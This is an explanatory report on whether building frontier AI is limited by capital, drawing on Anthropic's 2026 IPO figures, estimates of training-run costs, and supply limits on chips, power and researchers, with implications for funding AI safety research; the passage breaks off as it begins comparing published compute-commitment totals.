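# Whether building frontier AI is limited by capital, and what that means for funding safety research

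## What it means to say that frontier AI is limited by capital

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few organisations that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. Building these models costs billions of dollars a year, and most of the money comes from investors and paying customers. Research into making them safe costs much less, and donors fund part of it. Prospective donors soon encounter the claim that frontier AI is "limited by capital". People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and what a donor should conclude depends on which of them is true.

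### Compute, training and inference

Anthropic's biggest expense is compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes as the specialised chips, data centres and power that a developer needs to train AI models and run them for customers. Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. For example, suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Together the chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 24 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs $48 million.

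Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Experiments, failed attempts and later adjustments also use compute, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the total compute for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They counted a model as frontier if, when it came out, it was among the ten models that had used the most training compute. Training compute is a workable stand-in for capability, though better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

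Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or do work. A developer pays for training before the model has earned anything, and pays for inference each time somebody uses it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run the model and modify it. They pay for their own inference but not for the training, so a university group can study the internal workings of a model it could never have afforded to train.

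### Running costs and money committed in advance

News about AI spending mixes two kinds of figure. A running cost is the cost of what a developer uses in a given period. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the developer uses it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent roughly $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, while its purchase commitments and leases stood at $900.9 billion. Of those commitments and leases, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. Comparing the $900.9 billion with a charity's annual budget therefore compares nearly two decades of spending with one year of it.

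Developers sign these contracts early because they need the capacity before they can know what it will earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company loses customers to competitors if it reserves too little, and that revenue may not cover the bills if it reserves too much. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Waiting is also expensive. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that such capacity costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year deal.

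Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to get out of than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic owes Google a minimum regardless of use, while either side can end the contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. According to Reuters, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier and smaller total of $518 billion. That total and the $900.9 billion use different accounting, so the 80% may not apply to the larger figure.

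A similar gap appears for a single model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million, and that the price of buying the hardware for that run was $800 million. The lower figure is amortised, so its hardware part covers only the value that the chips lose during the run, since the owner can use them again afterwards. They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value in a year, which means that a three-month run accounts for about 8% of the chips' initial value. They connect the higher figure with "capital barriers to entry", because somebody has to put up the whole price before the first run begins. A newcomer can rent chips instead, but at frontier scale the owner will usually want a long commitment, and a newcomer without revenue has little to back one with.

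### Three claims behind one phrase

"Limited by capital" can mean that capital is a barrier to entry, so an organisation must be able to raise a very large sum before it can compete at the frontier. This is a claim about organisations outside the frontier, and comparing the sum required with what various organisations could plausibly raise would test it.

Others mean that capital is the binding constraint on developers already at the frontier, so a little more of it would speed up progress now. The test is whether a developer's models would improve sooner if it received an extra billion dollars this quarter. They would not if chip makers had sold out, or if a finished data centre were still waiting for its grid connection.

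The remaining claim is that capital sets a growth limit, a point beyond which spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate because investors and customers will not supply the next increase. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 80. How long such growth can last depends on revenue, which nobody can forecast well. Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* reports a calculation by Michael Burry, an investor sceptical of AI shares, that Anthropic's revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027, or nearly fourfold a year, to meet its commitments. It also reports that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, considers anything from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion possible for Anthropic's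 revenue in 2036, a range so wide that a growth limit could be close or a long way off.

Capital can be an entry barrier without being the binding constraint or a growth limit. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in the bank, and competing with it would take $20 billion, which few others can raise. Capital is then an entry barrier. It is not the binding constraint, because the chip makers have sold their whole output for the year and more money would not speed the developer up. Nor is it a growth limit for now, because investors would willingly fund several more doublings of its spending.

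Suppose instead that chips are plentiful and a competitive model costs $5 million, which hundreds of companies and universities can afford. The developer has spent its last funding round and is waiting for a larger one to close. Capital is now the binding constraint, but it doesn't keep anyone out, and investors are still willing to put in more money. Or suppose that the model costs $5 million and the developer has cash to spare but cannot find enough researchers. Its spending triples every year, and its investors will go no higher than $50 million. Spending can triple twice more, to $45 million, but not a third time. Capital sets a growth limit in this case, but it doesn't keep newcomers out or slow the developer's current work.

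In late 2026, Anthropic largely, though not entirely, resembles the developer that has billions in the bank and too few chips. Asianet Newsable reports that the company had about $131.8 billion in cash reserves in September, and Tom's Hardware quotes its statement that "customer demand exceeds available compute". But commitments due within a year would use more than half of that cash. The $5.0 billion of short-term purchases also shows that money could still buy more compute, at a worse price. And a shortage of compute for customers does not by itself show what limits research. How much capital limits a developer therefore depends on how much sooner each additional dollar brings progress and what the developer has to pay for chips.

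Signs of a growth limit are just as hard to interpret. At the end of October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to roughly $20 billion, according to *The AI Landscape* (2026), a newsletter. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic sold far more shares than planned, at a price above its target range, and raised a total of more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). One developer's trouble in a falling market may reflect that developer's situation, or conditions that month, more than the amount of capital that exists for AI.

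### Safety research and who pays for it

Safety research is work to understand, measure and reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. Some researchers test whether a model would help a user break into computer networks or make a weapon. Others trace the calculations inside a model to find out why it gives the answers it does. Others look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend, or design ways to supervise a model that might not do so.

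Developers fund much of the safety research, using revenue and investors' money. Developers' staff can work on unreleased models and have large amounts of compute, but they also work for the company that sells the product. Charities make grants to independent institutes, academics and students. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Governments run testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and award research grants. Universities contribute their academics' salaries and time, usually with far less compute than a developer has.

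These sources of money partly overlap. *The AI Landscape* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Rijo reports that Anthropic recorded a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion in a single quarter for its donation matching programme. These figures do not show how much of the money will go to safety research.

Investments and donations also have different limits. An investor who puts a billion dollars into a developer receives shares and hopes to sell them for more, so a developer can raise far more than it currently earns if enough people believe in its future earnings. A donor gets no money back and can't give more than they have, however promising the project is.

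### The argument to be tested

One can combine these pieces into a five-step argument about what donated money is for and how the need for capital affects the oversight of AI. The steps do not all depend on the same claim about capital.

1. Frontier development needs very large and rising investment. "Very large" is the entry-barrier claim. "Rising" assumes in addition that spending has not yet reached a growth limit.
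2. Charities cannot match that investment. This needs only the entry-barrier claim, together with an estimate of what donors have to give.
3. Donated money must therefore work in some way other than building frontier models. This too rests on the entry barrier. A stronger version, on which a gift to an existing developer would make little difference, is easiest to defend if capital is not the binding constraint.
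4. Dependence on capital leaves few developers, which may help oversight, because a government has fewer organisations to inspect. This needs the entry barrier, and needs it to last.
5. Dependence on capital ties developers to their investors, which may hinder oversight, because investors who want growth may resist delay. This needs capital to be the binding constraint, either now or at a time that the developer can foresee. The tie tightens as a growth limit approaches and investors can afford to be choosy.

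The third step does not necessarily follow from the second. A charity that cannot pay for a whole frontier developer might still buy a small stake in one early on, when shares are cheap, and gain some influence. Also, if much of donors' wealth consists of shares in AI companies, it rises with the same valuations that let those companies raise more capital.

As for the fourth step, last year's capabilities may be cheap even when entry to the frontier is expensive. If their price falls quickly, a government may find a handful of developers at the frontier and many organisations a short distance behind, some running open-weight models on their own machines. Inspecting only the frontier developers would then cover the newest risks but miss the older ones.

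On the fifth step, Anthropic's ownership is mixed evidence. Amazon holds 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and Hindustan Times notes that both also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the board, so on paper outside investors cannot order the company to hurry.

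The pressure can come from contracts instead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company must pay for much of its compute regardless. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that to pay for what it has ordered, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A developer in that position has a reason to avoid a long delay for safety testing even if no shareholder asks it to.

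## What a frontier developer spends its money on

Public estimates of what an AI model cost usually cover only the final training run. They leave out the developer's other spending on compute, such as for research and serving customers, so they make the frontier look much cheaper to reach than it is.

### Estimating the cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so researchers estimate it from the hardware used. Cottier and colleagues, mostly from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, did this for 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023.

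Their preferred method gives the amortised cost, in which the hardware counts only for the value it loses during the run. They started from the price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it in computing per dollar. The cost of a run is then roughly

value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous rate of loss that leaves a chip worth 28% less after a year. For example, a chip worth $30,000 that runs for 90 days adds about $2,400 to the cost. Cottier and colleagues then added the electricity. By this method GPT-4 was the most expensive model that any developer had announced, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra came next at $30 million. On average the AI chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between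 them 17%, which leaves about a tenth for energy.

Multiplying the chip-hours by what cloud companies charged to rent the same chips gave costs about twice as high on average. An overestimate was expected, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private prices. Two published figures for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of two without either being a mistake.

Neither method includes staff pay. For OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues added the compute for experiments and the pay of researchers, engineers and managers. Staff then made up 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figure is the least certain. For most of the models, they had to guess how much of their time the people listed on the paper had given to the work, with a middle value of 20%. Much of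 the pay was also in equity, which is hard to value in a young company. Without equity, staff account for 19% to 33%.

The researchers' estimate of 2.4-fold yearly growth in training cost has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and using rental prices gave almost the same rate. They had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, which were not sold to the public, and excluding models trained on those chips raises the growth rate to nearly 3-fold a year. They then extended the trend from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by January 2027. Growing GPT-4's $40 million cost 2.4-fold a year for those 3.8 years gives a similar figure, about $1.1 billion.

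In late 2026 that forecast looks about right, though the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, from the size of the data centre. It assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of each range gives roughly $0.4 billion. For a model of that date, the trend implies about $0.4 billion at rental prices, or about $0.2 billion by the preferred method.

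### A worked example

The same arithmetic works for a larger run. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the peak speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of this in practice. Engineers call this percentage utilisation. Chips fall short of 100% mainly because they spend time waiting for data.

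- Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
- The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.
- At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $0.7 billion.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rent and utilisation. The run would cost $0.5 billion at $1.50 per chip-hour and $1.0 billion at $3. Utilisation can matter even more, because training now includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference, which usually runs at lower chip utilisation than ordinary training. If half of the FLOP went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take about 870 million chip-hours and cost $1.7 billion.

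Halving the $0.7 billion, to convert from rental prices to the method Cottier and colleagues prefer, gives about $0.35 billion, slightly above their trend for mid-2025. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, the largest run would pass $1 billion in late 2026.

Finishing this run in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips working at once, and buying them would cost far more than the $0.7 billion rent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front price of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 145,000 chips need about 0.16 gigawatts, and a data centre of that size would cost around $6 billion, nearly nine times the rent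 for the run.

As with GPT-4, the purchase price is so much higher because it also covers years of further use of the chips. Here it also includes the building and its power supply. The buyer can recover most of the $6 billion only by putting the chips to further use, such as more training, serving customers or renting them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, so other companies pay most of the purchase price.

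### Final runs and the rest of research

Using all the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied those 350 million chip-hours in a little over eight days. Even a very large final training run therefore uses only a small part of a frontier developer's computing capacity for the year.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of a company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) goes to the final training runs of the models it releases. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, it was 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The rest was spent on work such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that the company never released.

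MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending, $141 million and $216 million over a year, when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because developers spend the money some months before a release. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars as in the worked example, but with a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and a rent of $1.50 to $3. They drew 50,000 random combinations of these values to see how much the result could vary.

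OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the figures for the last quarter were still projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion of total R&D. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, R&D would come to $6 billion, and the final runs would be about 8% of it. Either way, the final runs cost about half a billion dollars in total. Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

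The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute that it bought from others, so the true share there may be lower than 12.3%. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs. Their percentages are shares of dollars, and final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but final runs would be the larger part of R&D spending only if several of these errors had understated their share.

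This can be reconciled with the estimate by Cottier and colleagues that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, which would make the final run at least a quarter of the total. They counted only the compute that went into one model and drew on evidence from older models such as GPT-3, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research, including research that led to no product.

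A headline about a model's "cost" may therefore refer to any of several very different sums. Here are rough figures for the run in the worked example.

| What "the cost" includes | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Value that the hardware loses during the final run, plus energy | $0.35 billion |
| Rent for the final run | $0.7 billion |
| Rent for all compute used to develop this model, at 1.2 to 4 times the final run | $0.8–2.8 billion |
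| All of the developer's R&D compute, if this run is 10% to 23% of it | $3–7 billion |
| Price of a data centre large enough for the run | $6 billion |

None of these sums includes staff costs. In early 2025, the low cost that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for one of its models drew wide attention. That figure is based on the price of renting chips for the final training run.

An organisation that wants to compete at the frontier will have to pay for the experiments that show which run is worth doing, as well as the rent for the run itself, unless it can learn from others which run to do. Companies behind the frontier may be able to learn this by reading publications or by training on the output of better models. They would then need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. The share at MiniMax was 22.6%, which fits this prediction, but at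 Z.ai it was only 12.3%, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, includes the company's own figures for revenue and total compute, but not how much of the compute went to training. Tom's Hardware estimated that amount, and the table lists its estimates separately from the reported figures.

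| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Reported |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Reported |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Reported |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

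The bottom row is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. It includes Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so it is broader than research. The reported cost of serving customers depends on how Anthropic divides the cost of its shared pool of chips, and the company does not disclose its method. If final training runs took the same share of the bottom row as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the half-year, spread over every model it trained for release.

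On these estimates, training, research and internal use rose from about half of Anthropic's compute to about two thirds in a year. The split for the whole of 2025 falls in between, with Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, putting Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion and its inference at $2.7 billion, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. These numbers rest partly on a company projection from December 2025, but the projection's revenue figure of $4.5 billion was close to the $4.6 billion Anthropic later reported.

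After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Marketing and the fees of resellers such as Amazon and Google reduced this to 66 cents. A chip shortage partly explains why Anthropic spent so little on serving customers. With more chips, it would have served more customers and spent more on doing so.

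Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17.0 billion for the half-year, and a little over half of that went to compute. The other large expenses were pay and the $3.2 billion that Hindustan Times reports for sales, marketing and partnerships.

Anthropic spent more in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion on revenue of $17.0 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of those expenses, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in the previous six months, and about half of it went on costly short-term capacity. Anthropic earned about $1.71 of revenue per dollar of compute, down from $2.08 in the second quarter.

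Over a longer period, Anthropic's compute spending has grown much faster than the cost of a single training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares the third-quarter rate, close to $40 billion a year, with $433 million in 2023. Part of the gap between this fourfold growth and the 2.4-fold growth in training cost comes from serving customers, of whom Anthropic had few in 2023. A company that is catching up with a larger rival may also grow faster than the industry for a while.

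### Operating results and the $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $693 million in the first half of 2026. The company had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second, and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" result, which excludes the donation charges and pay in shares, and which was a profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter. This somewhat overstates how well the business is doing, because paying staff in shares uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company.

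The net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times the operating loss. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value then triples, the shares are worth $3 billion, and so is the note. Accounting rules treat the note as a debt, so the company has to record a $2 billion loss. The company hasn't paid out that $2 billion, and when the investor converts, it will issue shares instead of repaying the loan.

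Anthropic therefore reports its largest losses when investors value it most highly. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, but its net loss for that quarter was $66.3 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The charge for revaluing notes was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. This charge has a real effect on the other shareholders, because the noteholders receive shares for much less than they are now worth, but it does not measure what building frontier AI costs. Subtracting the revaluation and the operating loss from the $80.7 billion leaves about $7.6 billion of other non-operating items.

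Cash is a better measure of how much investors have had to contribute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion and notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. On those figures, Anthropic has used only about $10 billion of outside money since its founding in 2021, and customers have paid for most of its compute. Building a company like Anthropic still requires raising more than $10 billion, because suppliers sign multi-year contracts partly because they can see the $131 billion it still holds.

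### OpenAI's compute in 2026

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, so its accounts are not public. Epoch AI reports that it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure is a plan for the whole year, so it is not strictly comparable to Anthropic's rate of nearly $40 billion, which is based on one quarter of actual spending. The gap between the two companies had probably narrowed by the autumn, because OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold (You).

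In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The same split in 2026 would put about $25 billion into R&D. If final training runs still take about a tenth of R&D compute spending, as they did in 2024, OpenAI will spend around $2.5 billion on the final runs of all the models it releases. A single run costing more than $1 billion would fit within this sum, which adds indirect support for Cottier and colleagues' forecast. The one-tenth share is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from a single year in which OpenAI's R&D compute budget was about a fifth of the 2026 estimate.

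## Whether money, chips, power or people set the pace

Anthropic has plenty of cash but not enough compute to serve its customers, so whether capital is its binding constraint depends on what another billion dollars would buy it this year.

### What another billion dollars would buy

At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 chips for a year. Anthropic's compute spending is running at nearly $40 billion a year, so an extra $1 billion would buy it about 2.5% more compute. That spending has been growing about fourfold a year, or 2.5% every six or seven days, so the extra billion would put Anthropic about a week ahead of where it would otherwise be.

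This assumes that 57,000 more chips are available to buy. Suppose instead that chip makers can deliver only a million chips this year, and that developers buy them all at $30,000 each. If every developer had 10% more to spend, they would bid the price up to $33,000 and still get a million chips in total. If only one developer had more to spend, it could outbid the others and leave fewer chips for them. Capital can therefore limit how many chips one developer gets without limiting how many the industry gets.

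Money has more effect over two or three years, because chip makers and data-centre builders add capacity in response to high prices and advance orders. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of the Google chips it expects to use will not arrive until 2028 to 2031.

### Chips and memory

Events in 2026 fit the short-run case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% between January and May, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. That spring, Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Counting both data centres, the price is less than $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.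 The deal has since grown to about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The Colossus chips already existed, so Anthropic's money moved them from one developer to another.

More money could not have produced many new chips within the year, because very few companies can make some of the parts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The market for machines that print the most advanced chips scores 10,000, which means it has a single supplier. Advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data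 to the processor fast enough to keep the processor busy, scores 4,174, with three firms supplying essentially all of it.

Akimitsu argues that a higher price for such an input barely changes the cost of the finished product, since the input is a small part of that cost, and that the real danger is losing the input altogether. Chip buyers would therefore readily pay more for memory or packaging, but paying more does not help while the suppliers' factories are full. The index alone cannot show that they are full, since a monopolist may have spare capacity. Rising rents for chips are better evidence of a shortage.

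Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A company selling shares has a reason to blame supply for any limit on its growth, but Anthropic also paid a premium for short-term compute, which it is unlikely to have done if it had idle chips.

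### Electricity

The chips also need a building with a power supply. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that there was a "huge shortage of the power and labour needed" to meet demand for AI. They expect Anthropic to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and the company aims to double this in 2027. An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so growth would slow from about 2.5-fold in 2026 to twofold in 2027. In May, Epoch AI also cited outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. The forecasts may count capacity differently, but the gap would be consistent with some capacity arriving late.

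Energy is a small part of the cost of developing a model, so developers can afford to pay far more for it. A faster grid connection is harder to buy. Anthropic's prospectus lists connection delays caused by permits, lawsuits and supply problems among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, IBTimes UK reports. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for every grid upgrade its data centres need, but paying for upgrades does not guarantee a permit.

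A developer with enough money can get around some of the limits on power. Muppidi and Huang note that former cryptocurrency miners and "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out computing power) already have land and electricity and can deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic has signed a $50 billion deal with one of them, Fluidstack. Observer mentions a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which the Financial Times reported but Reuters could not confirm. As with chips, a rich developer can quickly take over existing supply, in this case sites that already have power, but new supply takes longer.

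### Researchers

A developer short of chips might spend its extra billion on researchers instead. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, about 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It has clearly been able to hire, though the total includes sales staff and others who do no research. Much of the hiring at the top of the field also takes researchers from rival developers. In 2025, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI.

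Extra researchers could make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, or they could end up waiting for chips to test their ideas on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which happens by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. This elasticity is the percentage by which a developer raises its ratio of compute to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means that each can largely replace the other, while a value near 0 means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

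Whitfill and Wu collected figures on pay, headcount and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if the two are substitutes.

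Their second model counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a developer can afford. As frontier models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, yet developers spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not substitute researchers for it. This model gives an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

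The data are not good enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But if final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, the rest was about nine times as large as the final runs. An error by the same factor in every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption matters more in the second model, which also controls for training compute. With research compute fixed at one third of training compute, that control leaves only changes in headcount to explain, so an elasticity near 0 is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which model is right.

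Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress, but leaves this out of its model. Both cite Whitfill and Wu on this point, so neither adds much independent support.

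AI systems are also taking over some of the work. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. Running Claude takes chips, so a developer that replaces staff with its own models eases its shortage of people but worsens its shortage of compute.

### The November share sale

Anthropic had little trouble raising money in 2026. In May, it announced that it had raised $65 billion privately, partly to expand its compute (Anthropic, 2026). At the end of September, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

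In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. The company raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to business partners. Adding the new money to the September balance gives about $237 billion, before fees and anything spent since. That would pay for six years of compute at the third quarter's rate.

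When the sale took place, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, WGCU reports, and investors were worried about how AI companies were financing themselves. Anthropic's shares still ended their first day 17% above the offer price, so the company could probably have raised more.

Investors were less keen on the businesses that supply developers. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, said the firm had cut its investments in AI infrastructure, which includes chip makers and data-centre builders. This matters to Anthropic because it rents most of its compute, and some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money. Anthropic has warned that if those suppliers cannot borrow, or must pay more to borrow, capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

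### Why published commitment totals differ

The best argument that capital will soon bind is the size of Anthropic's compute commitments, for which journalists have published at least five totals.

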